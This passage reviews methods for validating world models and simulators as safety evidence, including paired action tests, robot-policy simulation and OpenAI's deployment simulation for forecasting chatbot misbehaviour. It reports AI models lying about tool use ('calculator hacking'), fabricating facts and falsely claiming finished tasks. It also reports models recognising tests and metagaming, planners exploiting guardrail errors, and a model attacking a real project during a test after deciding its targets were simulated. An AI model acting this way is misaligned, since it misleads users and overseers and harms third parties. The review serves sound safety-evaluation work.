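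The table gives the scores as R², where 1 is perfect. For effects, a score below zero is worse than predicting no effect.

| Model and task | Current value | Real effect, from actual images | Effect predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Cheetah (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, Cheetah (5 versions) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
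| LeWorldModel, Finger Spin (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

All three versions of LeWorldModel represented the runner's current speed, but their predictions of how actions would change it were far worse than assuming that the actions did nothing. The predicted change in the whole latent state pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change, so a test that compared only whole latent states would have missed the problem. But the part of the predicted change that corresponds to speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times as large. This is enough to explain the R² scores, because a prediction that is unrelated to the real effect and g times as large has an R² of about −g², which here gives −2.9 to −6.8.

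The size of the error is less certain than it appears from the scores. For LeWorldModel on Cheetah, the readout explained at most 20% of the variation in real effects even when it used the actual images. Vakalis also trained the readout only on encoded images, and predicted latent states may differ from encoded ones in ways that make the readout less accurate but would not matter to a planner.

PreJEPA did not reproduce the severe failure, but all five versions shrank the predicted effects towards zero and did worse than the readout on the actual images. This milder error could still be dangerous in action licensing, because a guardrail that compares acting with abstaining will allow the action if the model predicts almost no difference between them. On Finger Spin, only one of the three versions of LeWorldModel did worse than predicting no effect, but all three did worse than the readout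 on the actual images.

Vakalis draws narrow conclusions. The study covers two tasks, one quantity in each, and five steps. It does not identify the cause of the errors or show that they make a planner fail, and a more complex readout might recover information that the linear one misses. The test is also often inconclusive. On a shared set of starting states and actions, LeWorldModel failed the second gate in states typical of a trained controller. In a separate audit of three TD-MPC2 models, none got past the first two gates. In DreamerV3, only one of six internal representations passed the first gate in every version tested, so a failure at that gate may mean only that the tester read the wrong representation.

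### Accurate rewards and wrong movements

Developers often judge a world model by how well it predicts reward, the score that a planner tries to maximise. Vakalis also compared five released sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, using a simpler test that did not pair actions. The test measured how far the predicted movements were from those the same actions produced in the environment.

Models with larger errors in predicting movement generally earned lower returns (total reward), with a rank correlation of −0.90. All the models had small reward-prediction errors, between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model had nearly the best reward predictions but the worst movement predictions, and its return collapsed. Five related models on one task can't establish a general rule, but they show that checking only the reward error can miss a serious failure.

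On this simpler measure, LeWorldModel's error was less than half that of TD-MPC2, but LeWorldModel then failed the paired test. Much of a runner's position five steps later probably depends on its momentum, whatever the action. A model can therefore predict the effect of momentum well and still get the difference between two actions' effects wrong, and a guardrail relies on that difference.

### Data that include varied actions

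Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, examined how training data affects predictions about actions. They retrained only the part of TD-MPC2 that predicts how the state changes, using 100,000 interactions from one of three sources: a uniform grid over the robot's workspace, expert demonstrations, or demonstrations with random noise added to each action. They slightly changed an action in both the simulator and the model and compared the effects over five steps. Their Action Perturbation metric divides the size of the error by the size of the real effect, the same ratio that was 2.4 for the harmful network model.

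The models trained on plain and noisy demonstrations were about equally good at predicting the state, but the one trained with noise was better at predicting the effects of changed actions, by about 16% when pushing a cube and about 48% when inserting a peg. The noise probably helped because the experts rarely made the slightly different movements used in the test. The grid data gave the worst results on both measures. Gaggar and colleagues leave open whether a better score leads to better plans, and their test requires exact resets.

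Do-JEPA, Resani and Shi's training method, penalises errors in the predicted difference between paired runs, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The control model received the same runs as separate examples, so any improvement came from comparing the runs rather than from extra data.

In a task where a robot pushes a block, training on 10,000 pairs reduced the error in predicted latent effects by 28.4%. The error in predicting the block's actual movement fell by 13.5% when Resani and Shi trained and tested on natural sequences of actions, but in another test it was 3% higher in cases where the block moved. In a second environment, the method reduced effect errors by about 20% when the objects' mass and friction changed, but ordinary predictions of what would happen next became over 50% less accurate. Adding the new penalty to an already trained model avoided this loss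 of accuracy and still reduced effect errors by about 13%. Developers who use the method need to set aside pairs for testing, ideally with different kinds of states and actions.

### Scenes that look the same but behave differently

The tests so far give the model whatever the camera shows, but the effect of an action may depend on something invisible. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated scenes that look nearly the same but differ in their physics. In one scene, a robot pushes a wall with the same movement each time, and the wall slides or topples depending on the friction of the floor. In another, a robot pours a liquid that may flow like water or like honey.

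GPT-5.5, a language model that can interpret images, was asked to predict what would happen when a ball rolled down a ramp into various objects. When the prompt gave little information, it sometimes predicted that the ball would miss. When the prompt described the ball's material and the collision, it usually named the relevant physical effects but often failed to predict which outcome would occur. For example, it might answer that a cup of water could tip over, when in the simulation the cup tipped and spilled. LTX-2, a video generator, was given the first frame and a description of the collision with the cup, but its video showed both the ball and the cup moving incorrectly.

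These results mostly describe a few examples, so they don't provide failure rates, and later models may do better. Some of the questions also have no single right answer. If a picture doesn't show whether a tower is made of wood or steel, a correct model should give a probability for each outcome, and Thorpe and colleagues accept an answer that expresses this uncertainty. The results are more useful as a guide to designing tests. Testers who save only states with normal friction will learn nothing about a slippery floor, even if they try every possible push. They have to vary hidden properties such as friction deliberately, so they first need to know which ones matter.

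### Dangerous actions with harmless endings

Testers can't safely start a fire in a real kitchen to check a model's prediction. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead used accident reports and safety guidance to write the 909 cases in *ICAT*, which are set in homes, laboratories and factories. Each case gives a video generator a starting image and an instruction that leads to danger, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil, but doesn't reveal the consequence. They generated eight videos per case with each of six systems. Human raters checked whether each video kept the dangerous starting conditions, showed the risky action, and then showed the documented consequence with the right severity.

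The best system, Veo 3.1, kept the conditions and showed the action in 515 cases. It showed the right consequence in 121 of these, or 23.5%, even though the score used only the best of its eight videos. Sora 2's rate was 17.3%, and the other four systems never showed the right consequence. Three of those four showed no sign of it in any of their 754 qualifying cases. Most of the videos without the documented harm continued as if nothing had gone wrong. In a check of 1,385 of them, only 8.5% showed some other plausible hazard.

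Frozen food dropped into hot oil doesn't always start a fire, so the 23.5% doesn't estimate how often the system is right about danger. A correct model would show each outcome as often as it really happens, and nobody measured those frequencies. Some videos may also have ended before the harm appeared, although according to the sources it began within three seconds of the action in 94% of cases. Still, these objections don't plausibly explain hundreds of cases without a single accident.

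Commercial generators may also have learned to avoid violent images. Sora 2 refused 42% of requests, and the systems could show many of the hazards when prompted to. Whatever the reason, a guardrail that relied on these videos would allow a dangerous action because the video showed a harmless result.

Lai and colleagues also compared 72 pairs of safe and risky versions of a scene. Among the pairs in which both videos followed the instructions, Veo 3.1 showed a hazard 21 percentage points more often in the risky version, and Sora 2 15 points more often. The videos from these two systems therefore reflect the danger in a scene to some extent. The other systems showed no hazards in either version.

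### Two ladders of evidence

Papers on world models report different kinds of evidence, from realistic video to robots that succeed at tasks. Two recent proposals rank this evidence by the claims it can support. Yu and colleagues rank evidence that a model is useful for making decisions. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) ask when engineers may count a video model's assessment of a robot or car as safety evidence. Both proposals number their levels from L0, but the same number means something different in each.

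| Level | Decision use (Yu and colleagues) | Safety evidence (Oefinger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The output looks realistic | The video looks realistic and stable |
| L1 | Predictions match held-out records | Different actions produce correspondingly different results |
| L2 | The output fits the instruction and the scene | Reactions match reality within declared conditions and a declared time limit, and the model refuses other cases |
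| L3 | The output obeys basic physics | Testers can detect failures and tell whether the model or the tested policy caused them |
| L4 | Changing the action causes the correct change | Success in the model predicts success in reality within the declared conditions |
| L5 | Predictions of rewards and outcomes are accurate | |
| L6 | The model ranks fixed policies correctly | |
| L7 | Using the model improves real decisions | |

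A paired test provides L4 evidence on the first ladder. Yu and colleagues consider that level a strong candidate for the minimum requirement, because a model can reach the lower levels without responding correctly to actions. On the second ladder, a paired test can establish L1 and contribute to L2, but L4 requires agreement with real-world outcomes.

The second ladder is also stricter than the first, because a model has to pass every level below the one it claims. On the first, a model that produces no images could do badly at L0 and still be useful at L7. Oefinger and colleagues have not yet tested whether their levels are sufficient or in the right order. In particular, their L4 requires only a correlation between simulated and real results. Like ADWM's rankings, such a correlation would not show that the predicted failure rates are right.

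They applied their lower levels to two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Given a command such as turning left or stopping, each model generated video for 400 driving scenes. A separate program then estimated the car's path from the video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video in image features (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Distance from real video in motion features (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
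| Carried out the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest time tested with average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the more realistic video, but Epona followed the driver's commands better and for twice as long. Someone who chose a simulator by video quality would have picked the one that followed commands less accurately. The comparison involves only two models, so it doesn't show how often the more realistic model is worse at following commands. Oefinger and colleagues also generated Epona's videos themselves but used published ones for Vista.

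A model can also follow a command without correctly predicting its effect. A car with worn brake pads should skid when the driver brakes hard. A video in which it stops neatly would score well for following the command but would wrongly show the braking as safe. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the models' responses against measured physics, which L2 requires.

### Planners that find the model's mistakes

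Average accuracy overstates safety when a planner picks the actions, as in the example of the 100 treatments that did nothing. Even one wrong prediction can lead the planner to choose a harmful plan. Suppose it can choose from 1,000 plans. All but one have a 1% chance of causing harm, and the model predicts these correctly. The remaining plan has a 50% chance, but the model predicts zero. A planner that minimises predicted harm will always choose that plan, even though the model's average error is only 0.05 percentage points and a test of 100 plans picked at random would miss the bad one 90% of the time.

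This is called model exploitation. It can happen even when the planner has no hidden goal and no information about the error. A more thorough search can make it worse by reaching more of the model's errors.

Yu and colleagues propose measuring the exploitability gap, the predicted value of the planner's chosen policy minus its real value. In the example, the predicted chance of avoiding harm is 100% and the real chance is 50%, so the gap is 50 percentage points. They surveyed roughly forty papers on using world models to train, test or guide robots and found essentially none that reported this gap. Most tested predictions against records, measured the robot's final success, or did both.

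A resettable environment makes the gap fairly easy to measure. Testers let the planner search for plans that the model rates highly, then run those plans from saved states. In the example, five runs of the chosen plan with fresh random numbers would have a 97% chance of revealing the harm. Developers can then correct the model, but they have to repeat the search afterwards because the planner may choose a plan that depends on a different mistake. If the simulator shares the model's mistake, the gap will look small even though the plan is actually dangerous.

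Another defence is to train several copies of the model and reject plans on which they disagree. Vakalis found that disagreement between copies of PreJEPA was a useful guide to error for actions typical of a trained controller (rank correlation 0.68) but not for random actions (0.03). Disagreement was more informative in some other models. Adding a penalty for unfamiliar states had helped with PreJEPA, but it made the ranking of errors slightly worse in both models where Vakalis tried it without refitting. The copies can also agree on the same wrong answer, especially if they learned from the same data, and a planner will favour plans where this happens.

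The same problem affects a guardrail that judges another system's proposals. If the system can try many proposals or train against the guardrail's decisions, it will tend to find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly allows. Testers therefore need a search at least as powerful as the system they plan to deploy. Otherwise, the system may find mistakes that the testers missed.

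## Simulated trials compared with real outcomes

Testers can find mistakes that a world model shares with the simulator used to test it only by making predictions in simulation and then measuring what happens in reality. Google DeepMind did this with robots in December 2025, and OpenAI did it with chatbots in June 2026.

### Robot policies in generated video

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, examines whether a video generator can predict how well a robot policy will perform. The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot data. This model receives the current camera images and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the images that should follow. To test a policy, the team gives it the generated images, uses the movements it outputs to generate the next ones, and repeats this for eight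 seconds. Human raters then judge whether the robot in the video completed its task.

The main comparison used eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, each tested on five tasks, such as putting a bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. The team varied the objects, the background and the wording of the instructions, which gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They tried these in the simulator and on real robots. The study includes more than 1,600 real trials, counting later experiments on altered scenes.

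The team measured ranking errors with a score called mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. Let R_i be the real success rate of policy i, and let n be the number of policies. For each pair of policies,

violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j violation(i, j)

The score averages each policy's worst violation across all policies, and a perfect score is 0. Suppose three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in real trials, and the simulator predicts 10%, 20% and 15%. The simulator has reversed the second and third policies, whose real success rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the score is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.13.

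The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low.

The team also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect the success rate least and the unfamiliar object most. Its MMRV across the kinds of change was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. With so few points, that correlation could be due to chance. When the team compared five policies on the altered scenes, the predictions again correlated strongly with real results, especially for the cloths and toys. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the policies harder to tell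 apart.

The videos also helped explain failures. When the team told the best policy to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached instead for a banana, a more familiar object. A developer could use failures like this to decide what training data to collect.

### Choosing a policy and setting a safety limit

Good scores on these two measures don't show that the predicted rates are right, as with ADWM's rankings of AI agents. But a developer who only wants to find the best policy can still rely on the simulator.

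Checking whether a policy meets a safety limit requires accurate predictions of how often it causes harm, not just a correct ranking of policies. Suppose two policies cause harm in 2% and 4% of real runs, the simulator predicts 0.5% and 0.9%, and the limit is 1%. The predictions rank the policies correctly, but both policies would be approved even though their real rates exceed the limit.

The Veo simulator understates success, and the same flaw can make a policy look less dangerous than it is. For example, if the simulated gripper fails to pick up a knife that the real one would have picked up, the video also leaves out any injury the robot might have caused with the knife. Understating success therefore errs on the side of caution only if harm simply means failing the task.

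Developers could use real trials to correct the predicted rates, provided that the error is stable. Evidence from other simulators suggests that it often isn't:

- *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models with a physics simulator on eight policies. One of the models understated the success of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, and its errors grew with the policies' competence. A correction based on weak policies would therefore have been too small for strong ones. The other model, PrimeSim itself, ranked all eight correctly and was never off by more than 7 points.

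- In *DreamTrue* (2026), also checked against a simulator, the baseline models overstated success, most clearly where policies did badly. They generated videos in which the robot completed the task after failing to grasp the object.

- *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in its learned simulator than on real robots, the opposite of Veo's error.

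The real trials would be too few to estimate the correction for rare harms. Even if all 1,600 trials had tested a single policy and none had caused harm, the true rate of harm could still be almost one in 500.

Simulated and real success rates can agree very closely. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model called HF-WM predicted the success rates of six policies over 540 evaluations, with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. But HF-WM received each policy's action sequence, so the policies did not react to the generated images. If the actions were recorded in the real trials, they could reveal the results, since a robot that reaches for the same cup twice probably missed it the first time.

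Agreement also depends on which policies the testers choose. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The eight policies in the Veo study were versions of one system trained on human-operated robots, so they were less likely to exploit the video model's mistakes than a planner that uses the model to search for actions.

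### Searching for unsafe behaviour

The Gemini Robotics Team also used the simulator to look for behaviour that would be dangerous to provoke on a real robot. They generated scenes containing a hazard and paired each with an instruction. They then used a language model to keep only the cases where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction, and where something was ambiguous, such as which bottle to pick up or where to put it.

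In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team recreated these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

A failure confirmed on a real robot is valid evidence even if the simulator is flawed, just as past records can disprove a model but not prove it right. These tests are also relatively undemanding for the video model, which only has to show the policy a believable scene and follow its movements. A rater can recognise the danger without seeing the laptop's screen break. But the study gives examples rather than rates. Anyone using the simulator as a guardrail would need to know how often the real robot behaves dangerously in scenes where the simulated one was safe, and the study does not report this.

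The team acknowledges that the simulator models contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The runs last only eight seconds, and the system cannot yet generate consistent views for a minute or more. Many household tasks take longer than that, and errors can accumulate with every step.

### Replaying conversations through a new model

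OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, predicts how often a new chatbot will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.

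2. Have the new model write the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.

3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, a problem it had no specific release test for.

4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.

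5. If the company releases the model, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

Because the new model writes its own responses, the method doesn't need importance weights, but the prefixes still come from conversations with the old model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal identifiers removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The study included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about those uses. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about having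 finished a task.

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4. The first two were that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming no change from the previous model, and better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT responses.

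The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the day after the second registration, so the team could not have fitted the forecasts to them. However, the final method was not in place before the release.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The published rates for GPT-5.4 include some striking successes and failures. These are six of the 20, per 100,000 responses:

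| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low and suggested that the behaviour had almost disappeared, when it had more than tripled.

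Over the three releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the simulation was better than the Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they detected no violations by any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, a much less decisive difference.

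Before release, a developer also can't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, and can only see which forecasts differ a lot from the current rate. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from the previous model's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in only five of them. Williams and colleagues instead judge direction by comparing simulated rates for both models, which can cancel errors that affect both. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't predict the new rate.

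For the rates themselves, the first hypothesis failed. The preregistered score for a forecast p, when K of N sampled responses show the behaviour, is

loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss means that the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). Its higher loss on fabricated facts roughly cancelled its lower loss on lying about tools. Most of the remaining difference came from calculator hacking, and without that category the two methods would have had nearly equal average losses.

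Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the no-change forecast, and that their simulation has some fixed bias. The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference comes from how the categories were grouped, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly where rates changed.

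The second hypothesis had somewhat more support. The simulation beat the Challenging Prompts forecast in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team does not count this as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts registered before release, p was 0.13.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others under every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. The error sizes in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) are more informative. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, while the worst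 errors were roughly ten times larger.

### Errors from the environment and from the prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real service, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. After release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by also replaying prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4:

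forecast / actual = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / actual)

The first ratio compares two simulations that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. The second compares a simulation of GPT-5.4 with the real GPT-5.4 on the same kind of conversation, so it measures how faithful the simulated environment is. The two errors can partly cancel, and if one doubles the estimate while the other halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

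The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment contributed a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was generating responses through different software from the live service, a problem it has since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict how users will behave.

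The environment is harder to reproduce when an agent uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files and online services, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it was during that run, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. OpenAI tested it on about 120,000 runs by agents that its employees had used. A GPT-5.4 judge compared real and simulated runs, and mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

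A simulated run that looks real can still be wrong about what an action does, as the driving models showed. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less helpful when the new agent takes a very different path. Those are also the runs where a new kind of harm is most likely. Replaying GPT-5.4's own runs through GPT-5.4 gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones, which is stronger evidence for the simulator than realistic-looking runs. This tests the simulator on the kinds of actions GPT-5.4 takes, but not on actions that only a newer agent would take.

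### Failures too rare to find

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handles a billion messages a day could produce nearly 5,000 such failures daily without a usable estimate from the simulation.

The threshold for the third hypothesis is higher, about one in 35,000, because it concerns kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is looking for yet. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will detect anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour with a rate of one in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing any that are at least this common is at most 5%. The audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found none.

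There is little evidence that the audit detects the misalignment it should. In a retrospective test, it found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was relatively common. The team had no other case to test the audit on, because calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, but that would bring back importance weights and their problems. A larger sample also won't help if the failure depends on a new ability. If no earlier model could send emails, for example, the old conversations won't contain requests to send them.

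### What a single response leaves out

Each replay ends after one response. In real use, that response becomes part of the conversation and affects what the user writes next. Suppose a new model is slightly more likely to agree with a user's delusion. In each replay, it continues a conversation in which the old model had been challenging the delusion, and its one response may look harmless. After release, it would continue a conversation in which it had already agreed and the user had become more convinced.

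The forecast for emotional reliance, which probably builds up over a conversation, was too low by a factor of three. This may be an example of the problem, although the test environment could also be responsible. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That doesn't show that later turns are unimportant, because simulating them also requires a model of the user, and the available data cover only how people responded to earlier chatbots.

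People also adapt to a new model over weeks and months, as they discover what it can do and bring it different tasks, or start to trust it with decisions they used to make themselves. The study measured outcomes between 7 and 21 days after GPT-5.4's release, and that model closely resembled its predecessor. The finding that changed prefixes caused errors of at most about 2.5 therefore applies only to early adaptation to a similar model. Williams and colleagues warn against treating this finding as evidence that the method would still work after a large change in what models can do.

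In the typical category, the rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during that time. Using the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older GPT models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in real use.

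The logarithms of the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When the five models were ranked from best to worst for each kind of misbehaviour, the average correlation between the predicted and real rankings was 0.57. Williams and colleagues compared three of the models and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

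WildChat works poorly for agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for other kinds. A behaviour also has to occur in about 0.003% of responses to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

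Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error grew roughly threefold, presumably because the grader can't tell from the final answer alone that the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their responses misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree so closely. Everyday conversations may reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. If the second explanation is right, both rankings are less useful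 for judging the risk of a rare disaster.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better when it detects a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Replaying real conversations should reduce this problem because the prompts come from ordinary users.

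Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how it was being overseen.

| Setting | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
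|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.1% |

The model recognised nearly every conventional test but could hardly tell the simulation from real use. Its explanations suggest it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

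These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing GPT-5.2's own conversations. A new model might detect that the earlier responses in a prefix differ in style from its own, and any model might detect a simulated tool over hundreds of calls. The comparison also doesn't show that other tests fail for this reason. OpenAI draws many of its tests, including the Challenging Prompts, from real conversations, and says those tests don't have the same problem.

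A model can mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). Testers therefore have to check that a sandbox is isolated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

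## Randomised trials and effects that spread between units

In a randomised trial, experimenters take actions in the real system and choose at random which cases receive them. Randomising removes confounding, and because the experimenters know the probability of every assignment, they can also calculate how far chance alone could have shifted the result. But they treat only some cases and compare them with the rest. If the cases affect each other, this comparison can give a badly wrong estimate of what would happen if every case were treated.

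### Using a trial to test a model

Testers should write down the model's prediction before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. For the power network, the harmful model from the first example predicts that rerouting has an effect of −9.8 percentage points. The real effect is +7 points, an increase from 11% without rerouting to 18% with it.

The number of cases needed in each group to tell two failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart is about

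n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning the trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true rates are p₁ and p₂. For 18% and 11%, the formula gives about 393 cases per group.

A trial of that size has a standard error of 2.5 points. If its estimate is exactly 7, the 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 11.9, and the harmful model's prediction of −9.8 is far outside it. Rejecting that prediction would take only about 68 cases per group. But a prediction of +5 points would pass because it falls inside the interval, and distinguishing it from the true effect would take about 4,800 cases per group.

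An action can be approved only if the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of the limit. If an action has no effect on an 11% failure rate, a trial with 393 cases per group will typically give an interval from about −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, so it can't rule out an increase of 4 points. Rare harms need much larger trials, and detecting a rise from one failure in a million to two in a million would take about 24 million cases per group.

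A trial large enough to measure the average effect may also be too small to check a model's predictions for particular conditions. Distinguishing a 30% rate from a 20% rate under strain requires about 290 strained cases per group, and distinguishing 6% from 2% in calm conditions requires about 373 calm cases per group. The trial with 393 cases per group has only about 197 of each kind in each group.

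The coin toss prevents confounding only if analysts compare the groups it assigned. Suppose the operators refuse to reroute a strained network, even when the coin toss assigns it to rerouting. The rerouted cases are then all calm, with a failure rate of 6%, and comparing cases by the action taken brings the confounding back. Comparing them by the coin toss gives failure rates of 13% for the group told to reroute and 11% for the other. This 2-point difference is the effect of the instruction to reroute, so testers should compare it with the model's prediction for the instruction.

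In a system that already approves actions, testers could run such a trial by withholding a random fraction of the approved actions. The trial would provide no evidence about actions the model rejects.

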